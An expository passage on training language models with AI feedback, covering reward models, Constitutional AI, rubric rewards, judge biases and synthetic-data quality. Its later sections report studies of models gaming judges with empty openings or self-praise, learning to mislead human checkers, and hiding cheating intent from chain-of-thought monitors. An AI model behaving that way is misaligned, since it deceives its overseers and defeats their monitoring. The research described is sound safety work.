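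Pairwise preferences are the easiest feedback for a judge model to give, because it doesn't have to apply a numerical scale consistently. Numerical scores are quicker to collect, but they tend to cluster, and equal scores provide no signal for reinforcement learning. A rubric divides the judgment into small questions, some of which are nearly as easy to settle as whether code passes a unit test. A critique contains no score and usually affects training through the revised answer that follows, in which case both the answer and the judgment are synthetic.

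### From one comparison to a new habit

Ms Reyes has asked for her €240, and the agent has written two replies. In Reply A, the agent tells her that the airline cancelled the flight and the money is on its way to her card. The judge picks Reply B, which gives the same facts after three sentences of apology.

To turn such choices into a reward, developers fit a reward model, just as they do with human choices. The formula for this comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In full, with r for a reply's score, it is

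P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

The reward model is trained to give high probability to the choices the judge made, so its loss on one comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen reply beats rejected reply)

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.8. These scores imply a 0.45 probability that the judge picks B, and the loss is 0.80. The training step raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to the 0.55 probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome.

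A single comparison changes very little, but the judge makes thousands. If it picks the more apologetic of two otherwise equal replies 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then raises the agent's average score, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Under that objective, the best possible agent is one whose odds of writing a long apology are the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.85/β). If the agent originally apologised at length in 20% of its replies, the result depends on β as follows:

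| Penalty β | Replies with a long apology after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

The judge preferred the shorter reply three times in ten, but with a weak penalty the agent almost never writes one, because the reward model has turned a mild preference for longer replies into a fixed bonus for each one. The same happens with human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the agent's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum.

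### Constitutional AI

Lambert calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for preference training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not harmless, so it complied with most harmful requests. The only human guidance on harm was a few worked examples and a list of about ten principles, called the constitution.

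In the first stage, the model corrects its own replies. In one example from the paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly a crime. After a second instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, the model advises against the hacking. The request and the new reply have the same format as the original pair, so the cycle can run again with another principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

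In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge chose the one that better fit one of the principles. The researchers mixed these choices with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Constitutional AI trains on model-written answers in its first stage and uses AI feedback in the strict sense in its second. The second stage depends on the first because a model that always complies would produce two harmful answers for the judge to compare, and choosing the less harmful one would teach the model to decline only slowly.

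Crowdworkers who compared the finished 52-billion-parameter models found the constitutional ones less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the constitutional models, because the raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier work had rewarded evasive answers, so the models trained on their labels were evasive. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from changing what counted as a good answer, and better instructions to human labellers might have achieved the same gain.

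Anthropic's methods have changed a great deal since then, but it still has a constitution for Claude. Anthropic says its other training data may include human preference labels that agree with the constitution. It also says it will check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the constitution.

### RLAIF, self-rewarding models and mixed labels

The 2022 paper also coined the term RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. They trained two models to summarise posts, one using human preferences and the other using preferences from a larger model. Human raters preferred the model trained on human preferences to the starting model 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI preferences to the starting model 71% of the time. When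 raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. AI feedback also helped when the model providing it was no larger than the model being trained.

The next year, Archit Sharma and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that some of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in results like this came from using a better model. In many RLAIF projects, a weak model such as GPT-3.5 had written the answers for fine-tuning, and the stronger GPT-4 had then acted as the judge in a second stage of training. When GPT-4 wrote the answers too, fine-tuning alone often did better than the two-stage procedure. The objection is weaker for a developer at the frontier, which has no better model to imitate and can only judge its own model's attempts.

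In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University had one model both answer prompts and judge the answers, which makes the method self-play as well as AI feedback. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer in each set to the lowest. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard chat test had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its scores agreed slightly more often with human rankings. Its answers had also grown from about 1,100 characters to about 2,550. The chat test used a GPT-4 judge, and such judges favor long answers, so it is hard to say how much the model had improved.

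Later research has mostly focused on combining human and AI labels. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues collected both kinds of label for about 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict which comparisons should go to people. Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7 to 13% higher on the RewardBench test than those trained on either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. *Synthetic Data*, Manning's summary of a chapter by Lambert, similarly recommends sending hard or high-stakes cases to people and routine ones to an AI judge.

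Nobody outside the large companies knows the best balance of human and AI feedback. According to Lambert, no study has mapped it across all domains, partly because academics struggle to obtain good human data. Frontier companies still treat their human preference data as an important competitive advantage, which suggests that AI labels have not made it redundant.

### Rubrics as rewards

From late 2024, developers used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Many answers could be good, but each must list exactly five objects, all from different cultures, and a judge can easily check these hard rules. Softer principles, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity, also count towards the score.

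A model usually writes the rubric as well. A typical instruction asks it for 7 to 20 items per question, each with a weight, including negative weights for common mistakes. The reward can then be

reward = (sum of the weights of all items that apply) / (sum of the positive weights)

For the woman who wants to change her unconscious father's booking, the airline's rubric might give 5 points for leaving the booking unchanged until she shows that she has authority, 3 for explaining how she can do that, 1 for acknowledging her situation, and −2 for suggesting that she is lying. A sympathetic refusal that offers no way forward scores 6/9, or 0.67. A curt refusal that tells her which document to send scores 8/9, or 0.89.

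An agent that changes the booking at once, and is otherwise helpful and kind, still scores 0.44. If its other attempts at the task score lower, training will make the unauthorised change more likely. Developers can prevent this by giving a reward of zero to any answer that breaks a hard rule, but they have to decide in advance which rules justify a zero.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics to grade the answers. On a test of health advice, their best version scored roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that simply gave each answer a number. Breaking the judgment into parts seems to help most when the judge is small, because small judges are worse at weighing everything at once.

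### Cost, consistency and written standards

AI feedback saves enough money to change what developers can attempt. By Lambert's estimates of the price per label, five human opinions on each of 100,000 comparisons would cost $500,000 to $5 million or more, while one opinion from a model on each would cost less than $1,000. If the airline changes its policy on missed connections, it can edit a paragraph of the judge's instructions and relabel everything overnight.

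Written instructions also make the goals of training easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and that publishing them would not help much because nobody can summarise their combined effect, whereas anyone can read a list of ten principles and object to one. They admit they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should revise such lists. They also warn that automated supervision may make decisions more obscure. The effect of a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" depends mostly on what the judge counts as harmful, which is not written down.

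AI feedback can also reduce people's exposure to disturbing material. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had been paid less than two dollars an hour to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. An AI judge can read such material instead, but people still see some of it. For example, crowdworkers wrote many of the prompts behind Constitutional AI by trying to get harmful replies from a model, and others compared the finished models.

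### Noise and bias

A model judge's consistency is less of an advantage than it seems, because its errors can be consistent too. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about RLAIF that human preferences have high noise (error that varies from one label to the next) and low bias (error in the same direction every time), while a model's preferences have low noise and high bias.

Suppose five people label each comparison, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

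10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The majority is therefore right in 83.7% of cases. If a judge is right 80% of the time but always wrong on the same 20% of cases, its five labels for each case are the same, so their majority is still right only 80% of the time. This judge is more accurate than any single person or a panel of three, which would be right 78.4% of the time, but less accurate than a panel of five.

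Buying five labels per case isn't strictly necessary, because a reward model averages over similar cases. If 10,000 comparisons of refund replies each get one human label, about 7,000 of the labels are correct, and the reward model learns to score the better kind of reply higher. In the cases the AI judge gets wrong, every label is wrong, so more data only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

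The calculation for people assumes that their errors are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons contain a trap, such as a confident reply that is false. People are right in only 30% of these and in 80% of the rest, so their average accuracy is still 70%. The majority of five is then right in 78.6% of cases, slightly less often than the judge. With more labellers, the majority's accuracy never reaches 81% and eventually settles at 80%, because the majority of a large group gets the trap comparisons wrong as consistently as a single model would.

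Something like this happened when Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. Labellers also share errors if they follow the same misleading instructions or secretly use the same chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model. Labels from such workers cost as much as human labels and may carry the bias of an AI judge.

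Asking one judge repeatedly mainly removes noise, although Manning lists it among the ways to reduce a judge's biases. When Bai and colleagues averaged five samples of a judge's reasoning, accuracy rose only a little. Using different models as judges should reduce bias more, although perhaps less than developers hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

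### Position, length and authorship

Some of a judge's biases have nothing to do with the content of a reply. Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) that, with ChatGPT as the judge, the order of the replies alone could make a weaker model beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. Larger judges are less affected by order. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of each pair, their smallest judge chose the same position 56% of the time and their largest 18%. Position is the easiest bias to remove, because developers can ask in both orders and average the results.

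Swapping the order of the replies does not correct for a bias toward length. Dubois and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length on AlpacaEval, the chat test that Yuan and colleagues had used. Telling one GPT-4 model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 23% and 64%, and a statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%. People like long answers too. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training with reward models based on preference data.

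Judges also tend to favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare their own summaries of news articles with those of people and other models. GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries higher than human raters did. The better models became at recognising their own text through fine-tuning, the more they preferred it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) suggest a simpler mechanism, in which judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and their own text is among the most predictable. If so, the bias also extends to text by closely related models, and removing the author's name would not help.

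A model may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Much of the preference in strong models was justified. But when a strong model answered wrongly, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer its wrong answer. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

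Those wrong answers are one example of the errors that judges miss. In *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers in which exactly one was objectively correct. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, though models trained to reason did considerably better. Judges have improved since, but so have the models they grade. Training an agent to satisfy a judge does not penalize errors the judge misses, so the agent's mistakes can concentrate in the cases where a reader is least likely to notice them.

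### Optimising against the judge

Small biases become serious when training pushes hard against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Real human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand for the truth, fitted smaller reward models to its choices, and trained language models against the small ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The true score after reinforcement learning followed

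true score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The true score rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and then falls, returning to where it started at a distance about 2.7 times as great. The small reward model's own score goes on rising long after the peak, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Larger reward models and more labels moved the peak further out.

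The decline can be visible in the text. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became too harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or told nearly all of them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A judge that scored each of these reassuring replies separately may have rated it as kind, but a person who read twenty would notice the repetition.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case. The researchers trained a model on reasoning problems, using a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to skip the problem and write only an opening such as "Thought process:", which the judge often marked as correct. Several other judges, including GPT-4o, also accepted such openings or even a lone colon some of the time.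 The researchers then trained a judge on examples of this trick, which made it far less likely to accept such answers. This fix works for known tricks, but further training may produce new ones.

Rubrics make it harder for models to game the judge, but they don't prevent it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report models that learned to open by praising the user's question and to close by explaining how well their answer met every requirement, because the judge gave credit for the explanation. The researchers collected these patterns and added a rubric that penalised them.

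Training can also teach models to mislead human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on reward signals based on human judgment, then gave people a few minutes per question to check the answers. After training, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, though the models had become little or no better at the tasks. This problem isn't specific to AI feedback, but AI judges are cheap enough that developers can optimize against them far more before anyone reads the results.

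A model trained on a judge's scores can learn the judge's preferences, as the refund agent did with apologies, and can learn to ignore whatever the judge overlooks. Either can happen without the model knowing that a judge exists. The model may also learn to work out what a grader wants and supply it, which would be more troubling because its behaviour could change once it believes that nobody is grading. Its outputs during training look the same whether or not it is doing this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare the difficulty to that of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but had learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They use synthetic documents to give models contrasting beliefs, then look for differences in behaviour.

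There is some evidence that models think about their graders. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a task's scenario "metagaming", and found that it had increased across safety tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself. OpenAI notes that it may stop appearing in the model's written reasoning as training continues.

### Why graders should not read the reasoning

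Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If an agent plans to mark a booking as refunded without sending the money, it may write the plan there, and a monitoring program can catch it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reward usually depends on the final output and shapes the working only indirectly, so the working may still reveal things the model has learned to leave out of its output, such as an intention to misbehave.

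That advantage is at risk once a judge also scores the model's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model in programming environments where it could cheat, and had GPT-4o read its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, the model cheated less at first. With further training it went back to cheating, but no longer stated its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

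OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning at the frontier. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring of it. OpenAI itself has not always managed to follow this guideline. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had read the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

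Anthropic has had the same problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected far fewer episodes in the training of Opus 4.6. Because two leading developers have accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function, training software probably needs an automatic safeguard against it.

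Hiding the reasoning from graders may also be insufficient. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) describes two ways a judge that sees only the output can still affect the reasoning. First, a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning too. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

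*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) reported that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, which needs no grader, can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call this control an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. Based on it and a second proxy, how well models reason without writing anything down, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

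## Whether one term and one standard of quality can cover all these practices

Models can now produce every part of a conversation about a refund, and developers and lawmakers call all of it synthetic data. There is a good argument that no single standard of quality applies to all of it, and that the term is too broad to be useful on its own.

### The argument for separate standards

The argument has four steps:

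1. The practices generate different parts of a training record.
2. Each part has its own standard of quality.
3. The standards conflict, so a filter that improves one part can spoil another.
4. A figure such as "40% synthetic", or a claim such as "synthetic data is harmful", therefore means little until someone names the part.

These practices generate different parts of the training process, and each part has its own standard of quality because the model uses it differently. Answers should be correct because the model learns to reproduce them. Problems should be solvable and varied because the model practises on them. Simulated users should be as vague and impatient as real ones, since the model will later have to cope with real users. Opponents in self-play should be about as strong as the model, and judgments should be faithful to the standard the developers intended.

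The claim that these standards conflict needs more support, since developers can apply different standards to different parts of a conversation. Problems arise when they apply one filter to the whole conversation. Filters often favour text that is clear, polite and complete, which improves the agent's replies but removes the unclear, rude or incomplete user messages that the agent most needs to practise on.

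The rebooking example shows how quickly this can happen. There, 60% of real passengers state everything at once, and the agent learns to ask questions only if that share stays below 90% in training. Suppose the airline fits a simulator to real conversations after filtering them. The filter keeps every conversation in which the passenger stated everything at the start, and a fraction k of those in which a requirement came out later. The share of passengers who state everything becomes

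0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4k)

This share exceeds 90% when the filter keeps fewer than one in six of the untidy conversations. If it keeps one in ten, the share is 94%, and the agent learns never to ask.

Some developers deliberately include behavior that such a filter would remove. *PersonaForge* (2026) describes simulated users who reveal information gradually, contradict themselves and correct the agent, although a contradiction in the agent's own reply would be a defect.

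Two datasets that are both "40% synthetic" can teach a student model different things. For example, each conversation in a set might have 1,000 tokens, of which 500 set out the case and the rules, 100 come from the passenger and 400 come from the agent. Fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce only the agent's tokens. If a model writes only the agent's replies, 40% of the tokens are synthetic and the student learns to reproduce all of them. If a model instead writes 400 tokens of the rules, the figure is still 40%, but the student learns to reproduce none of the synthetic tokens. If people write everything and a model only chooses which conversations to keep, the figure is zero, although a model has shaped the set.

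Evidence that one kind of synthetic data causes harm may also not apply to another. The experiments on model collapse concern text that a model learns to reproduce, so they are poor evidence about a simulated passenger whose words are excluded from the training loss, because the model isn't trained to reproduce those words.

### Standards, failures and tests

| Artificial part | Standard | Typical failure | Suitable test |
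|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Correct and worth copying | A false promise that the student learns word for word | Comparison with a known result, or expert review of a sample |
| Rephrased document | Faithful to its source | Changed facts, lost rare content | Comparison with the source page |
| Problem or scenario | Solvable, varied and suitably difficult | Conflicting rules, near-copies, a checker with a loophole | Attempts by several agents, inspection of the successes, coverage of a taxonomy |
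| User's turns | As vague and impatient as real users, but true to the brief | Tidy messages that reveal everything at once | Comparison with real conversations, then a trial of the finished agent with people |
| Opponent's moves | Well matched to the learner | Private conventions, endless cycles | Games against people and separately trained agents |
| Tool results | What the real tool would return | A refund that the simulator forgets it has paid | Replay of recorded calls to the real tool |
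| Judgment | Faithful to the intended standard | Extra marks for length or a familiar style | Comparison with people, and changes to features that should not matter |

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses the last of these tests. It takes pairs of answers that people have compared and changes something irrelevant, such as the amount of technical detail or a cue about somebody's gender, without changing the answers' quality. If the judge's preference shifts, the cause is bias rather than poor reasoning.

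A similar method works for simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* plants defects in simulators and checks whether each metric detects them. A metric that scores how well the user fits her persona did no better than chance at detecting a user altered to favour the agent. A test for one fault can therefore miss another, even within one part of the record.

A single part can also have conflicting standards, as with the realistic customer who forgets her booking reference. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts it as an error if a simulated caller gives a vital detail and ends the call in the same turn, because the agent has no chance to act on it. A real caller might do the same. Developers therefore need to state what they want the part for, as well as name it.

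The most ambitious attempt at a common standard is *The LLM Data Auditor* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers six types of data, from text and tables to simulated environments. It groups measures under shared headings of quality and trustworthiness, but the measures vary widely. "Fidelity" for a table means statistical closeness to real data, while for simulated environments it includes the similarity of images. The framework is a useful checklist, but a fidelity score for one type of data can't be compared with a score for another. Because it sorts data by format, it also puts the passenger's messages and the agent's replies in the airline's conversations into the same category, text, even though they need opposite filters.

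Zhang and colleagues want developers to inspect synthetic data before training instead of relying on how well the trained model performs. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues nearly the opposite, that the quality of such data depends on how well it serves a particular purpose, since it may represent nothing in the world. The evidence on simulated users supports his view, because a simulator's resemblance to people did not reliably predict how useful it was for training. But for finding unsolvable problems or wrong answers, inspecting the data still takes fewer resources than training a model on it.

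### Kimi K2's training conversations

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a good test of the argument because its developers generated nearly every part of the conversations that taught it to use tools. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the pipeline:

| Generated component | Part of the record | Standard | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 tool descriptions | Task | Usable and varied | Worked down from broad fields, such as financial trading, to specific applications |
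| Thousands of agents | Task | Varied | Wrote different instructions and combined different tools |
| Tasks with rubrics | Task, and the basis of the judgment | Solvable, with a rubric that matches | Ranged from simple to complex and listed criteria for success |
| User's messages | User's turns | Lifelike | Gave each simulated user a persona with its own style |
| Tool results | Text the agent reads, like the user's turns | True to a real tool | Had the simulator keep track of earlier actions and produce some partial failures |
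| Replies and tool calls | Answer | Correct | Kept only conversations that met the rubric |
| Verdicts | Judgment | Faithful to the rubric and to the task's purpose | Used a model as judge |

They also took over 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub. About 87% of the tools in the collection were therefore synthetic, but this figure doesn't measure whether the agent's replies were correct or its simulated users lifelike. For programming tasks, they ran real code in real environments and checked it with tests.

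The labels mostly fit and the standards do differ, but the parts are less separate than the argument implies. A rubric, for example, is part of both the task and the judgment. If it omits the amount of a refund, a wrong refund will pass even when the task is clear and the judge follows the rubric exactly.

The pipeline also shows how the standards can conflict without any filter for politeness. The judge keeps conversations in which the agent succeeds, which is the right standard for an answer. Agents probably fail more often with difficult users, so the filter also changes the mix of users. Suppose half the simulated users are vague, and the agent succeeds with 80% of the clear ones and 40% of the vague ones. Vague users then appear in

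0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

of the conversations that remain. Conversations in which a tool fails would become rarer in the same way. Developers can correct for this by generating conversations until each kind of user has its planned share of the successes, though in this example a successful conversation with a vague user takes twice as many attempts. The Kimi Team's account of the pipeline mentions no such correction.

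Kimi K2 scored 66.1 on τ²-bench, well above the other open models in the team's comparison, and the team credits its synthetic conversations with a significant improvement in tool use. The score is good evidence that the training mixture as a whole worked, but we can't tell from it whether the simulated users were realistic or whether better ones would have helped.

### Information from outside the generator

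One objection to the argument is that all these practices share a limit. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, describes it. Let W be a fact about the world, G a generator that has learned something about it, and S the text that the generator writes. If S depends on W only through G, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; G)

Here I(W; G) is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing G reduces uncertainty about W. Rewriting, ranking or multiplying the generator's output can't make it contain more information about the world than the generator had.

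Suppose the question is whether the airline pays for taxis during a strike, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The correct answer carries one bit of information. If the generator's answer has an 80% chance of being right, it carries about 0.28 bits. Ten thousand help pages written by the generator from that answer would together carry no more information about the question. A student model trained on them might sound more confident than the generator, but it would be no more likely to be right.

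Now suppose the generator writes some pages with each version, and an employee who knows the rule discards the false ones. The remaining pages reveal the rule, so they carry the full bit. The theorem's condition no longer holds because the employee's choices depend directly on W, even though she wrote nothing. Each choice adds little information, at most one bit for a pass or fail verdict and three bits for picking the best of eight attempts.

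A check is outside the generator if its result depends on information about the world that didn't come through the generator. Real complaints, employees' decisions and the responses of the airline's booking system all count. A second model counts to the extent that it learned from different data. The generator rereading its own work doesn't count, because this adds no new information.

The outside source can be a set of assumptions instead of collected data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) argues that a simulation can be reliable with little or no such data if its assumptions are sound, such as the rules of a game or the laws of gravity. Data based on poor assumptions can mislead even if it starts from real records.

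The theorem also does not account for the work needed to derive an answer. The rules of Go determine which moves win, so self-play adds no information in this sense, but it is a very effective way to find those moves.

Something similar happens with facts. The Kimi Team trained an early version of its model on encyclopedia text and tested it with short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. The rephrasings made the facts easier to learn but probably added few new ones, since the team checked them against the original text.

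This objection is a good reason to ask about outside checks for every part of the record, but which check is useful depends on the part. For example, a booking system can confirm that a refund went through, but not that the messages read like an annoyed passenger's.

Developers sometimes try to use one kind of check to improve several kinds of judgment. During reinforcement learning, Kimi K2 ranked its own answers to open-ended questions. Its developers kept training it as a critic on tasks with checkable results, hoping that its judgment of open-ended answers would improve too. But they warn that their rubrics discourage hedging and may therefore favour confident answers where doubt is appropriate. Training the critic on problems with definite answers seems unlikely to correct that bias.

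### Licences and audits

For some legal questions, it hardly matters which part of a training record the generated text appears in. If a provider's terms forbid customers from training competing models on its output, a simulated passenger's messages and an agent's replies both count as output, whatever the loss mask excludes. Van Duijn and colleagues list copyright and terms of use among the risks of generated data as a whole. A broad term is useful when developers need to search for such data. The Data Provenance Initiative, which audited the licences of more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets in 2023, let developers exclude datasets that contained text from OpenAI's models.

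An auditor also needs to trace data back to its origin. Offenhuber compares this to a chain of custody, the record of where a piece of legal evidence has been. Developers of synthetic data tend to focus instead on how well the trained model performs. If the airline's agent starts promising taxis that the airline does not pay for, good test scores won't help anyone find the training document that caused the error.

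These are good reasons to keep a broad term for disclosure, but weaker reasons to regulate everything it covers in the same way. Cofone and colleagues think that law and policy draw too sharp a line between real and synthetic data, because the risks depend more on how people made the data and what they assumed. They divide synthetic data into transformed data, which disguises real records; augmented data, which adds to them; and simulated data, which comes almost entirely from background knowledge.

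Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring program that had learned from the CVs of mostly male applicants and marked women down. Disguised copies of those CVs might have protected the applicants' privacy but would have kept the imbalance. Adding artificial CVs for women could have reduced it, if the assumptions about who succeeds in the job were sound.

### Preference leakage

The most serious objection to treating the parts separately is that errors can pass between them when one family of models fills several roles. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for a subtle form of this problem by measuring whether a judge model favours a student model trained on the judge's own answers.

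In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, both without earlier instruction training, were fine-tuned on each teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students by comparing their answers on two chat tests with 1,305 questions in total.

Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. For that student, the excess is

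[WR(i, i) − average] / average

where the average is taken over WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

The score was 23.6%, or a split of about 62 to 38, for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 27.9% for the equivalent Qwen students. It was close to zero when the pair was GPT-4o and Llama. Every large effect in the main experiment involved Gemini, so the size of the leakage may depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ. All of these models are now old.

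Using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the answers:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, and answered the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, and answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
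| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage rose with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, with no clear safe level. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The students had evidently picked up habits of style that their teachers favoured when judging.

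The study also supports specifying what role the related model played in producing the data. Leakage was 23.6% when the model wrote the answers for fine-tuning, and 5.2% when it only chose between pairs of answers and the student trained on those choices with DPO. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's role. Still, saying only that both students "used synthetic data from GPT-4o" would hide a more than fourfold difference in leakage.

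*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes a judge's bias towards its own model family from leakage, which it treats as a fault in the set-up. If developers train and test a model with overlapping signals, it can appear to improve even when an independent judge would see no improvement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene coach, sets out a check for both problems. The check compares each suspect judge with a control judge from an unrelated family, and flags a bias only if the difference is in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excludes zero.

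Tests with replacement judges give mixed results. *Agent Seer* (2026) re-scored its generated conversations with a Qwen judge instead of a Gemini one. Tool-use scores did not differ systematically, but the Qwen judge consistently gave lower scores for coherence. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that leakage is worst on subjective questions, but without human ratings nobody can tell which judge's coherence scores were more accurate.

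Rescoring an old transcript with a new judge can't remove the simulated user's influence on it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, therefore replaced both the simulated user and the judge and reran the conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 came first whether Claude, Gemini or GPT models filled the two roles. When GPT models replaced Claude models, GPT-5.4 lost 13.1 points and the other two agents lost an average of 25.0, which suggests that the GPT models somewhat favoured their own family. When Gemini models replaced Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 7.9 points and the others lost 5.2 each, which suggests the reverse.

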